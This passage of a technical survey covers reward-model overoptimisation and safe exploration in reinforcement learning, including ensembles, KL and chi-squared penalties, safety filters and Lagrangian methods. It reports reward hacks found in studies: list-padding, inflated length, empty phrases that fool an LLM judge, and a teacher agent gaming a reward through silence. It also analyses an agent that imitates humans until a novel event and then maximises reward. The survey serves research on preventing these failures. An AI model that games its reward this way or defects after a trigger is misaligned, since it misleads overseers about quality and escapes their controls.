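The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons, but they diverged once the team optimised against them. Two models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. When one model was used to select an answer, others from the same pretraining run tended to overrate it, while models from other runs scored it much lower. This suggests that pretraining largely determines how a reward model generalises to unusual responses, and that fine-tuning on the same comparisons doesn't remove those tendencies.

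When summarising Reddit posts, best-of-N selection using the largest reward models beat the unoptimised model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 90% with a pretrain ensemble. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores. In reinforcement learning, pretrain ensembles also had the fewest cases in which true quality, as judged by a larger reward model, fell as training continued.

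These gains are weaker evidence for pessimism than they appear, because the mean, which doesn't penalize disagreement, usually performed best or nearly best, and the minimum generally did worse than the other rules. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging out errors that the ensemble members don't share.

Several reward hacks survived with pretrain ensembles. In the assistant task, about 8% of both the answers labellers preferred and those they rejected contained lists. After reinforcement learning against a pretrain ensemble, about half of the model's answers contained them. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that claims less contains fewer errors. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these hacks to ensemble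 members making similar errors, which disagreement between the members can't reveal.

### Larger ensembles and more varied ones

Adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove the errors they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) considers reward models drawn independently from the same training process. As their number $n$ grows, the policy trained on their average score approaches the policy for the process's expected reward, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. If that expected reward equals the true reward, the policy approaches the optimum for the chosen KL penalty. If every training run tends to overrate lists, a larger ensemble only reproduces that preference more precisely. The theorem assumes bounded rewards and covers only averaging, but taking the minimum score has the same weakness when every member overrates the same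 response.

Greater variety may not be enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a language model on school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. A second copy of the model, or a different model, read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability it assigned to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

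They then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators, which were the model in training and frozen models from three other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model began to produce wording that most of the evaluators scored highly. Averaging logarithms already penalises a single low score quite heavily. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 100% and the fourth gives it 1%, the combined reward is the same as for a single evaluator at 32%. Rentschler and Roberts did not test using the lowest of the four scores as the reward, which could have delayed the collapse if one evaluator had kept giving the empty phrases a low score.

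### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

Most developers who want to keep a policy away from unfamiliar responses use a KL penalty instead of an ensemble. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. Training ended at a smaller divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without the penalty. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

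Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain why the penalty can fail even when training finds its exact optimum. In one of their examples, a prompt has four possible answers. The reference policy gives a decent answer worth 0.5 half the time and a worthless one 49% of the time. It gives an excellent answer worth 1 and a bad answer worth 0 each 0.5% of the time. There is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in 100 comparisons. The reward model may then have their values swapped and still fit the data perfectly.

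Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy depends exponentially on the scores, so one wrong score can change the policy greatly. Huang and colleagues add a second penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rather than its logarithm, as the KL divergence does. Making a response 1,000 times more likely gives a ratio of 1,000 but a logarithm of only 6.9. The table shows what each optimal policy does when the reward model has swapped the two rare answers.

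| $\beta$ | Bad answer, KL only | True reward, KL only | Bad answer, both penalties | True reward, both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.42 | 1.7% | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 2.9% | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.002 | 5.1% | 0.47 |

The reference policy's true reward is about 0.26, so training with a KL penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ is worse than not training at all. A well-chosen $\beta$ would fix most of the problem here, but the comparisons don't show that the reward model is wrong. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder example in which no value of $\beta$ works well.

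### What chi-squared preference optimisation proves

The chi-squared divergence suits this purpose because it limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. Let $e$ be the reward model's error on a response. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|e|\right] \le \sqrt{C^{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}, \qquad C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]$$

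More comparisons reduce the learned reward's average squared error under the reference policy. $C^{\pi}$ measures coverage and equals the chi-squared divergence up to a constant factor and shift, so penalising it makes the policy avoid responses for which the data provide little information about the reward. The full proof uses the difference between the errors on two responses, because comparisons only provide information about differences in reward.

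The algorithm, χPO, requires only a small code change to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as each response's implied reward and fits the differences in implied reward between responses to the comparisons. χPO replaces this reward with $\beta(z + \ln z)$, where $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and clips extreme differences.

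With $n$ comparisons and a suitable $\beta$, χPO's loss against any comparison policy $\pi^*$ is at most of order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward, $V$ bounds the differences in implied reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the network can represent. As in offline reinforcement learning, the data need to cover only one good policy. DPO's guarantee requires coverage of every policy that it might learn.

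This result goes further than most of the theory so far, because it doesn't require a table or a linear model. But it assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy, that training finds the exact optimum, and that both responses in each comparison came from the reference policy. It also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, covering one good policy is no longer enough for any algorithm. The factor $e^{2R}$ grows from about 7 when $R$ is 1 to about 22,000 when $R$ is 5.

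In a summarisation test with a one-billion-parameter model, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons against a fixed baseline after one pass through the data with $\beta = 0.05$. DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes with the same $\beta$, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. With $\beta = 0.005$ and four passes, χPO won 51.6% and DPO 0.5%. χPO's stronger penalty made training far less sensitive to bad settings but barely improved the best result.

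### When nobody knows where the responses came from

Many preference datasets break the assumption that the reference policy wrote the responses. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from a mix of models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't calculate. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) handles such data with an ensemble method called PEPO.

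PEPO splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains a small add-on to the same language model on each, using a slightly pessimistic version of DPO. The resulting models form an ensemble. Apart from a correction factor for each member, a response's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability that any member gives it. If three members give a response probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.02, its weight is 0.02. PEPO samples exactly from this distribution by drawing responses from one member and randomly rejecting those to which another member gives a low probability. Sampling takes longest when the members disagree, and Barla and colleagues suggest that the model could then reply that it doesn't know.

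On UltraFeedback, PEPO's responses beat the initial model's 76.1% of the time with a Llama model and 87.2% with Mistral-7B. χPO reached 70.7% and 82.8%, and DPO with an added imitation term reached 69.7% and 72.4%. Each figure comes from the method's best point in training. With further training, PEPO's win rate levelled off, while DPO's fell.

PEPO's guarantee applies only to tables of prompts and responses, and its bound grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of responses. Even for one prompt with ten responses and a 5% failure probability, the theorem requires 27 ensemble members. The experiments used two or three, because larger ensembles left each member with too little data. The large-scale runs also combined the members one token at a time, which only approximates the rule in the proof. Barla and colleagues leave open whether a similar guarantee is possible for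 general networks when the source of the responses is unknown.

### Caution in best-of-N sampling

Pessimism can also work without retraining the language model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, turn the novelty bonus of random network distillation into a penalty. They train a small predictor to reproduce the internal features of a reward model on the language model's ordinary responses. In best-of-N sampling, they subtract a multiple of the predictor's squared error from each response's score, so unusual responses score lower.

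The predictor was trained only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and was tested on harder mathematics and general reasoning as well. The table shows accuracy with 512 samples per question.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

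On GSM8K, the penalty prevented the later decline and also raised accuracy above 79.3%, the peak that the reward model alone had reached with fewer samples. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response worked best, because the reward model had become so misleading that giving its score any weight did harm.

The penalty measures how unusual a response is, not how wrong its score is. In one example, it moved the reward model's top choice out of 1,000 down to 996th place, probably because the response didn't give its answer in the required format. Format is a good clue in these tests, but a correct and original solution could be penalized in the same way. Predictors that reproduced the features more accurately tended to do slightly worse in selection, since they made smaller errors on unusual responses too. Yu and colleagues prove that the penalty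 improves on ordinary best-of-N sampling in a linear model under strong conditions, but for real networks its weight still has to be tuned.

### Errors that more data would not fix

Pessimism can detect an error caused by too few comparisons if the uncertainty estimate is large where data are scarce. The bad answer in the four-answer example is such a case, because the reference policy almost never gives it. But an ensemble can still miss this kind of error. The human comparisons showed no preference for lists, yet the ensemble that Eisenstein and colleagues tested still rewarded them. More comparisons of answers full of lists might have corrected this, but the ensemble did not reveal that these data were missing because its members made similar errors.

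Systematic bias in the feedback is harder to deal with. Suppose labellers prefer the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. With 100 comparisons, only some reward models in an ensemble may favour length, so a pessimistic rule stays cautious. With 100,000, they all favour length, so the uncertainty shrinks and the policy learns to write long answers. χPO's theorem would still hold, because it defines the true reward as whatever explains the labellers' choices.

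Correcting such a bias requires information from outside the feedback. Rentschler and Roberts gave their evaluator the correct answer in 10% of its prompts, and accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run. With correct answers in only 1% of prompts, accuracy fell slightly but did not collapse. This works for school mathematics, where the answers are known, but it is much harder to apply to questions that labellers often get wrong.

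## What does a trusted baseline policy still guarantee?

A few correct answers kept Rentschler and Roberts's training stable because they came from outside the learned reward. A baseline policy is also outside information, and a company may have years of experience with it. In OptPess-LP, the baseline supplies safe data until other policies pass a pessimistic test. Later algorithms use it in other ways, and several run on neural networks.

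### Earning a margin for exploration

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use the baseline as a standard of comparison. Their agent may explore as long as its total expected reward stays close to what the baseline would have earned. If all episodes start in the same state, the condition is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} V^{\pi^j} \ge (1-\alpha)\,k\,V^{\pi^0} \quad \text{for every } k$$

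with high probability. Here $V^{\pi}$ is a policy's expected reward per episode, $\pi^0$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ is the share of the baseline's reward that people are willing to give up.

Each baseline episode adds $\alpha V^{\pi^0}$ to a margin that exploration uses up. The warehouse robot's long route averages 0.6 deliveries per run. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the robot has to average at least 0.54, so each run on the long route adds 0.06 to the margin. The robot has no data on a new aisle, so its pessimistic estimate there is 0, and one trial uses 0.54 of the margin. It can try the aisle after nine runs on the long route. Once the data have raised the aisle's pessimistic estimate to 0.42, a trial uses only 0.12, the amount that two runs on the long route add. When the estimate reaches 0.54, trials no longer reduce the margin.

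The guarantee is cumulative, so it allows long stretches of poor performance. After 1,000 runs on the long route, the robot has a margin of 60 deliveries, so it could make no deliveries for the next 111 runs and still meet the guarantee. The condition also covers reward but not cost, so the short route passes easily with 0.95 deliveries per run, even though its 0.9 collisions per run are well over the budget of 0.5.

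The algorithm checks a new policy before running it by computing the lowest value the policy could have under any model in the confidence set. This is straightforward when episodes restart from a fixed state. Without restarts, exploration can leave the agent in a state where the baseline also does badly, so running the baseline doesn't immediately rebuild the margin. Garcelon and colleagues' proof for that case assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state. The time spent on the baseline can grow as the square root of the total time.

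With restarts, the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically, but the constants are again enormous. The bound is of order

$$\frac{H^5S^2A\,\ln(T/\delta)}{\alpha r_0(\Delta_0 + \alpha r_0)}$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps, $r_0$ is the smallest reward any action can earn, and $\Delta_0$ is the gap between the baseline and the best policy. For a problem with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, with $\alpha = 0.1$, $r_0 = 0.1$ and $\Delta_0 = 1$, this exceeds 15 billion episodes before the logarithm.

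As usual, the algorithm did better than its bound on a small problem. Garcelon and colleagues simulated a manager ordering stock for a shop with room for six items, with a baseline that earned 94% of the best possible reward. Over 70,000 steps and 100 repetitions, the conservative agent never broke the condition. The same learner without the condition often broke it early on, especially when $\alpha$ was small.

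### Dropping the table

The check requires a pessimistic value for every policy the agent has played, which Garcelon and colleagues get from a tabular model. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) replaces the model with importance sampling, which weights each recorded episode by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. The environment's transition probabilities cancel out of this ratio, so the method doesn't need to estimate them and works with continuous states.

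The proof now depends on overlap between policies. If a new policy makes each recorded action 10% more likely, the importance weight of a 300-step episode is $1.1^{300}$, or about 2.6 trillion. The theorem therefore assumes a limit on how much any policy in the class can differ from a mixture of the others. On MountainCar, a 300-step task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, Daoudi and colleagues found that the proven confidence intervals could make the agent too pessimistic, so they capped the intervals' width. The agent still never broke the condition, but the theorem doesn't cover the capped version.

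For larger networks, the method also drops importance sampling. Several networks estimate each policy's value, and the pessimistic estimate is their mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. The multiplier was 5 on one simulated robot and 1 on another, which needed more exploration. Because the networks tended to overestimate values, the method also needed a stricter condition than the actual requirement. For example, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and a tightening factor of 0.5, the agent aims for 90% of the baseline's reward when the requirement is 80%. The agent then explored safely "most of the time", over three runs. At this scale, the algorithm still keeps track of margins but no longer guarantees safety.

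### SOOPER: returning to the baseline in mid-episode

Garcelon and colleagues' agent commits to one policy for a whole episode. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), checks each action instead. It also constrains cost rather than reward, and the constraint applies to every episode separately.

At step $t$, the policy in training proposes an action $a_t$. The agent adds the cost it has already incurred in this episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes $a_t$ and then follows the baseline:

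$$\Phi_t = \sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^t\,\bar Q_c(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight. If $\Phi_t$ is below the budget $\tau$, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the baseline's action.

Suppose the budget is 10 and costs are not discounted. The agent has incurred a cost of 4, and taking the proposed action and then following the baseline has a pessimistic cost of 5. The total is 9, so the agent takes the action. One step later it has incurred 5, and the next proposal, which passes close to an obstacle, has a pessimistic cost of 6. The total is 11, so the baseline takes over.

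If an action passes this test, the agent can take it and then switch back to the baseline while staying within the budget in expectation. If the next action fails the test, the agent switches back. It therefore has to be pessimistic about only the baseline and, unlike OptPess-LP, doesn't have to certify the new policy as a whole. SOOPER can use its new policy from the start, for the part of each episode in which a safe return is still possible.

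Like ActSafe, SOOPER makes the cost estimate pessimistic by adding $\lambda\|\sigma_n(s,a)\|$ to the predicted cost at each step, where $\sigma_n$ is the model's uncertainty after $n$ episodes. With a discount of 0.99, a four-dimensional state, a noise level of 0.1 and the other constants set to one, the theorem's formula gives a $\lambda$ of 2,970. An uncertainty of 0.01 would then add almost 30 to the predicted cost of each step, when the highest real cost per step is 1.

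### Planning that ends at the switch

The agent trains its new policy inside a learned model of the environment, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the test would switch control to the baseline. The policy then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the baseline would earn from there. If a careful continuation would earn 12 and the baseline would earn 7, the policy earns more by avoiding the switch, but it loses nothing by switching when no safe continuation beats the baseline.

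Ending an episode early when the agent triggers the baseline turns the constrained problem into an ordinary reward problem that standard deep reinforcement learning methods can handle. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the agent had no way to learn that it was triggering the baseline, and its costs stayed high on the two tasks they tested.

The agent also earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states in the model. As well as helping it find reward, the bonus enlarges the set of things it may do, because better data reduce the pessimistic cost of returning to the baseline. ActSafe handles this in a separate phase that ignores reward, so its theorem says nothing about how badly the agent performs in the meantime. SOOPER's theorem bounds the total regret over $N$ episodes:

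$$\text{Reg}(N) \le O\left(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt{N}\right)$$

With the same high probability, every episode's policy stays within the budget. $\Gamma$ is the most information the data could provide about the dynamics. The exponent on $\Gamma$ makes the bound very sensitive to $\Gamma$, and the bound becomes linear in $N$ if $\Gamma$ grows as fast as the seventh root of $N$. With $\Gamma$ fixed at 10, hidden constants of 1 and rewards of at most 1 per episode, the bound is uninformative for the first 10 million episodes.

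### What the proof assumes and what the code does

| In the proof | In the experiments |
|---|---|
| A confidence set that contains the true dynamics at every state and action | The spread of predictions across an ensemble of neural networks |
| Dynamics with a known norm bound and known limits on how sharply they change | Simulated robots and a real car, with no such bounds checked |
| Additive Gaussian noise | Various disturbances, including noise in the actions |
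| Known rewards and costs, or calibrated models of them | Networks that learn both |
| A baseline that meets the budget under every model in the initial set | A policy trained in an altered simulator or on recorded data, with a penalty for uncertainty |
| A formula for $\lambda$ | A chosen value |
| An exact solution to the planning problem | A fixed number of training updates |
| A limit on expected discounted cost | Average undiscounted cost, usually over 128 episodes |

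Singh's measurements show why the ensemble is the most serious substitution. But a baseline with a lot of slack can hide the problem. If it uses only a fifth of the budget, the agent can underestimate the cost of returning to it severalfold and still be safe.

In their main experiments, Wendl and colleagues trained baseline policies for five simulated tasks under the wrong dynamics, for example with a pole of the wrong length, and then let the agents learn under the right ones. Only SOOPER kept its average cost within the limit throughout training on every task. Where other methods also stayed within the limit, SOOPER's reward was at least as high. SOOPER also worked on a task in which the agent swings up a pole using only small greyscale images. For this task, Wendl and colleagues trained an image encoder beforehand and used its features in the dynamics model.

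They then ran it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to a goal, choosing actions 60 times a second. The baseline came from a simulator. Across five seeds, the car ended with about twice the baseline's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit during learning. The car also improved safely with a second baseline, trained on roughly ten minutes of recorded driving.

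These are strong results for deep safe exploration, and they avoid ActSafe's warm-up of 200,000 steps without safety. The dangerous part of learning moves into a simulator or a dataset. But much of this success comes from the baseline. SOOPER stayed safe when Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, although the baselines had no prior exposure to such noise. They attribute this to the baselines being conservative enough. The baseline also sped up learning. On a navigation task with a smaller goal than before, agents that started from it improved, while agents that learned from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes.

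### Safety filters and shields

A safety filter also inspects each proposed action and replaces dangerous ones, but its rule is usually stricter than a cost budget, because the agent must never enter a failure state. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this interference need not stop the agent from learning the best behaviour, which engineers often worry about.

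A state is safe if some policy can avoid failure from there forever. A perfect filter changes only actions that might lead out of the set of safe states. A policy that never fails takes only actions that the filter doesn't change, so it earns the same reward with or without the filter. Any policy run through the filter takes only safe actions. The best filtered policy therefore earns the same reward as the best policy that never fails, and any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter.

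The comparison is with other policies that never fail, and these can earn much less reward than policies that are allowed some failures. If any chance of a collision counts as failure, the warehouse robot can never use the busy aisle, whereas a budget of 0.5 collisions let it use that aisle half the time.

Perfect filters are also hard to build. Computing one exactly becomes infeasible beyond about six continuous state variables, and the agent in the benchmark Oh and colleagues used observes more than 40 quantities. They tested two approximations on a simulated car. One filter uses a network to estimate whether a state is safe. The other simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car comes to a standstill, a known safe state, within a fixed time.

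Over five seeds and two tasks, the simulating filter had no safety violations during training. The network-based filter had some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. Both filters matched or exceeded the unfiltered methods' final reward. The simulating filter also sped up learning on a task that rewards driving fast near a wall.

In the simulating filter, a network chooses the fallback actions, but the simulator checks them, so a poor fallback policy makes the filter reject more actions without making it less safe. In the other filter, a network error can let a dangerous action through. The simulating filter therefore keeps its guarantee when it uses a neural network, but it needs an accurate simulator and a known safe stopping state, which a real car in traffic lacks.

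In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) replace the simulator with a learned model. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, needs only some initial data and a definition of failure. It trains an ensemble to predict the dynamics, and then a filter that avoids both failures and states where the ensemble is uncertain. As new data make the ensemble certain about more states, the next filter can be less strict. Over ten seeds, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods it was compared with. On a task with a pole balanced on a cart, it failed at most once per seed. On a walking robot with 17 state variables, the region where the ensemble was certain grew less and performance stagnated, so the method may struggle to explore larger problems.

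### A shield in tabular and deep form

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) allows a small probability of failure and can enforce rules about sequences of events, such as returning to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A backup policy learns to minimize the probability of a violation. The shield allows an action only if taking it and then following the backup policy would cause a violation with probability below a threshold $\epsilon_t$. If the thresholds add up to at most $\epsilon$ over the episode and the backup policy is safe enough at the start, the probability of a violation during the episode is at most $\epsilon$, whatever actions the main policy proposes.

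When the transition probabilities are known, this holds from the first step. When the agent has to estimate them from visit counts, each state-action pair needs on the order of

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 S\,\ln\frac{AS}{\delta}$$

visits, where $H$ is the number of steps within which a dangerous action shows its effects and $\epsilon'$ is slightly below the threshold. Take 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps again, with a 5% limit on violations spread evenly over the steps and $\delta = 0.05$. Ignoring constants, each pair needs about 590 million visits. "Each pair" includes the dangerous ones, so an agent in an unknown environment has to take dangerous actions many times before the guarantee against them begins.

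Performance in practice was again much better than the theory requires. Over ten seeds on a set of small problems, the versions that learned without known probabilities reached the required safety level in almost every case. Most of the exceptions were in the larger state spaces.

The deep version replaces visit counts with DreamerV3, a world model that learns from images, and estimates risk by simulating ahead in it. On the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers, it earned more reward than the methods it was compared with and had a low violation rate. But one of the two rules tested is close to what good play requires anyway, and even an unconstrained agent rarely broke it. The safety guarantee carries over only if the world model is accurate enough. The tabular theorem allows the predicted transition probabilities to be off by at most $\epsilon'/H$ for every state-action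 pair, which is 0.05% in the example, and nobody can verify that for a model of a video game.

### When the baseline is a prediction of trusted behaviour

A language model's reference policy resembles a baseline policy, but a KL penalty never hands control back to it, as SOOPER and the filters can do with their baseline. People also usually trust the humans who wrote the training text, at least in certain respects, rather than the reference policy, which is a model that predicts what those humans would write.

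Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that this gap matters. Suppose the trusted humans would never take a certain harmful action, and the predictive model gives it a probability of 0.1%. The model is still an excellent predictor, because the KL divergence of the humans' behaviour from it is only 0.001. A trained policy that copies the model exactly incurs no KL penalty, but its divergence from the humans is infinite because it sometimes does what they never do. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to a good model of the humans without being close to the humans. The chi-squared penalty limits the harm from wrong scores, but it doesn't close this gap because it also measures distance from the reference policy.

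Reinforcement learning widens the gap by searching for whatever the predictor has failed to rule out. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised predictor that considers every computer program as an explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts the humans well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some event $E$ that has never happened before, and then predicts a reward-maximising policy. Past data cannot distinguish the two, so the predictor must give the longer program some weight. If it is 20 bits longer, its weight is about one millionth of the shorter program's.

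A trained agent can wait for $E$ and then act as the second program predicts. The theorem states that, up to a constant factor, the KL divergence this requires is at most

$$d_0 + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi)$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something, $U$ is the reward to maximise, $d_0$ is a small constant, and the last term describes a number that combines the target reward with the predictor's probability for the history so far. For 20 bits, the divergence is about 14 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The agent pays it once, however long it then maximises reward. Spread over 1,000 tokens, that is 0.014 nats per token, which looks like very close agreement.

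More training data barely helps. It makes simple events that have never happened rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Using it instead of the KL divergence would be worse, because even with a perfect copy of the trusted policy as reference, only reward-maximising actions would become more likely.

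### The silent teacher

To test whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and served as the reference policy. The agent earned reward when a separate model judged the student's replies positive in tone. The team gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation instead of a penalty. Picking the best of 60,000 samples produces a divergence of roughly 10 nats.

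With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the budget. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a small divergence per token offers little reassurance. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

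An event that the agent can reach with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference policy has a probability of very roughly one in 22,000 under that policy. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher keeps responding with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent is further from real human behaviour than from the reference policy that models it, as the argument predicts.

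The experiment is small, with three usable runs at each budget, and it uses a deliberately poor reward. It also leaves part of the theory untested. The theorem depends on reward-maximising policies being simple, whereas silence is simple for reasons other than maximising reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure in full. The experiment does show that a KL budget can allow a one-time switch to behaviour that the trusted humans would hardly ever produce.

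### Asking for help instead of guessing

The proposed remedy is to be pessimistic about the baseline itself. The method keeps every predictor that is still plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns.

| Action | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
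| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 0.8, so with probability 0.2 it asks a human what to do. If one of the predictors is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted human does. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the human, which an ordinary reference policy doesn't guarantee. The policy also cannot take an action that the human would never take, such as C if the first predictor is correct.

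The guarantee requires human time. The sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, over all time steps, is finite, so requests become rare. But the probability could still fall as slowly as $t^{-0.34}$, which would mean about 14,000 requests in the first million steps.

No one has trained a language model this way, because the ideal imitator is impossible to compute and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation. They suggest that an ensemble might be a step towards one, but where a catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to recommend it without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant explanation of the data. Ensembles fine-tuned from one pre-trained model are poor candidates because their members tend to share errors.

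## Do deep safe RL algorithms keep within their cost limits?

Most deep safe reinforcement learning algorithms have no fallback for uncertain decisions, unlike the pessimistic imitator, which defers to a human, and SOOPER, which defers to a baseline policy. They learn from scratch and penalize cost, adjusting the penalty until the agent's average cost is about at the limit. On benchmarks, the better algorithms usually finish training close to the limit, but they often exceed it along the way, and an average within the limit can still include serious violations.

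### Turning a budget into a price

Write $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ for a policy's expected total reward and cost per episode, and $\tau$ for the budget. The Lagrangian combines them using a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which acts as the price of cost:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - \tau\right)$$

Suppose an adversary sees the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as low as possible. If the policy exceeds the cost limit, the adversary can make $L$ arbitrarily low by raising $\lambda$. If the policy is within the limit, the adversary can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which gives $L = J_r(\pi)$. Finding the best policy against this adversary is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

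Lagrangian methods reverse the order. They fix a price, train the agent on the ordinary reward $r - \lambda c$, and then adjust the price with a step size $\alpha$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\left(J_c(\pi) - \tau\right)\right)$$

The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the cost penalty, rises while the agent exceeds its cost limit and falls while the agent is below it. In general, minimizing over the multiplier after maximizing over policies, or the other way around, can give different values, and the second order can give a value above the expected return of any permitted policy. For constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), this difference, called the duality gap, is zero if some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

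This is because a CMDP can be written as a linear program, as *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains. If we describe a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair, reward and cost are linear in these frequencies, and averaging the frequencies of two policies always gives the frequencies of a third policy.

The warehouse robot's short route averages 0.95 deliveries and 0.9 collisions, and its long route averages 0.6 deliveries and 0.1 collisions. The budget is 0.5 collisions. With a penalty of 0.4375 per collision, both routes have a Lagrangian value of 0.775. The best permitted policy, which picks a route by a fair coin toss, averages the same number of deliveries.

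### What the theorem leaves out

Zero duality gap relies on mixing any two policies, and a network may not be able to represent the mixture. If the robot's network could represent only policies that always take the same route, the best permitted policy would be the long route, with 0.6 deliveries. The Lagrangian calculation would still give 0.775, so the gap would be 0.175.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy for each value of the multiplier. The Lagrangian isn't concave in a network's weights, so gradient training can converge to a poor policy and then adjust the multiplier based on that policy's cost.

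Even with perfect training, finding the right penalty per collision isn't enough to determine the policy, because at that penalty, 0.4375, the two routes and every mixture of them score equally well. Suppose the penalty starts at zero with a step size of 0.1, and the robot always takes the better route at the current penalty. After eleven updates the penalty reaches 0.44 and the robot switches to the long route. The penalty then falls to 0.40 and the robot switches back. This cycle repeats forever, so every second policy takes the short route, which averages 0.9 collisions.

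Violations can also cancel out under the budget of 25 that many benchmarks use. If policies alternate between expected costs of 0 and 50, their average cost is 25 and their signed total violation is zero, yet every second policy exceeds the budget by 25. OptCMDP's bound does not allow this cancellation.

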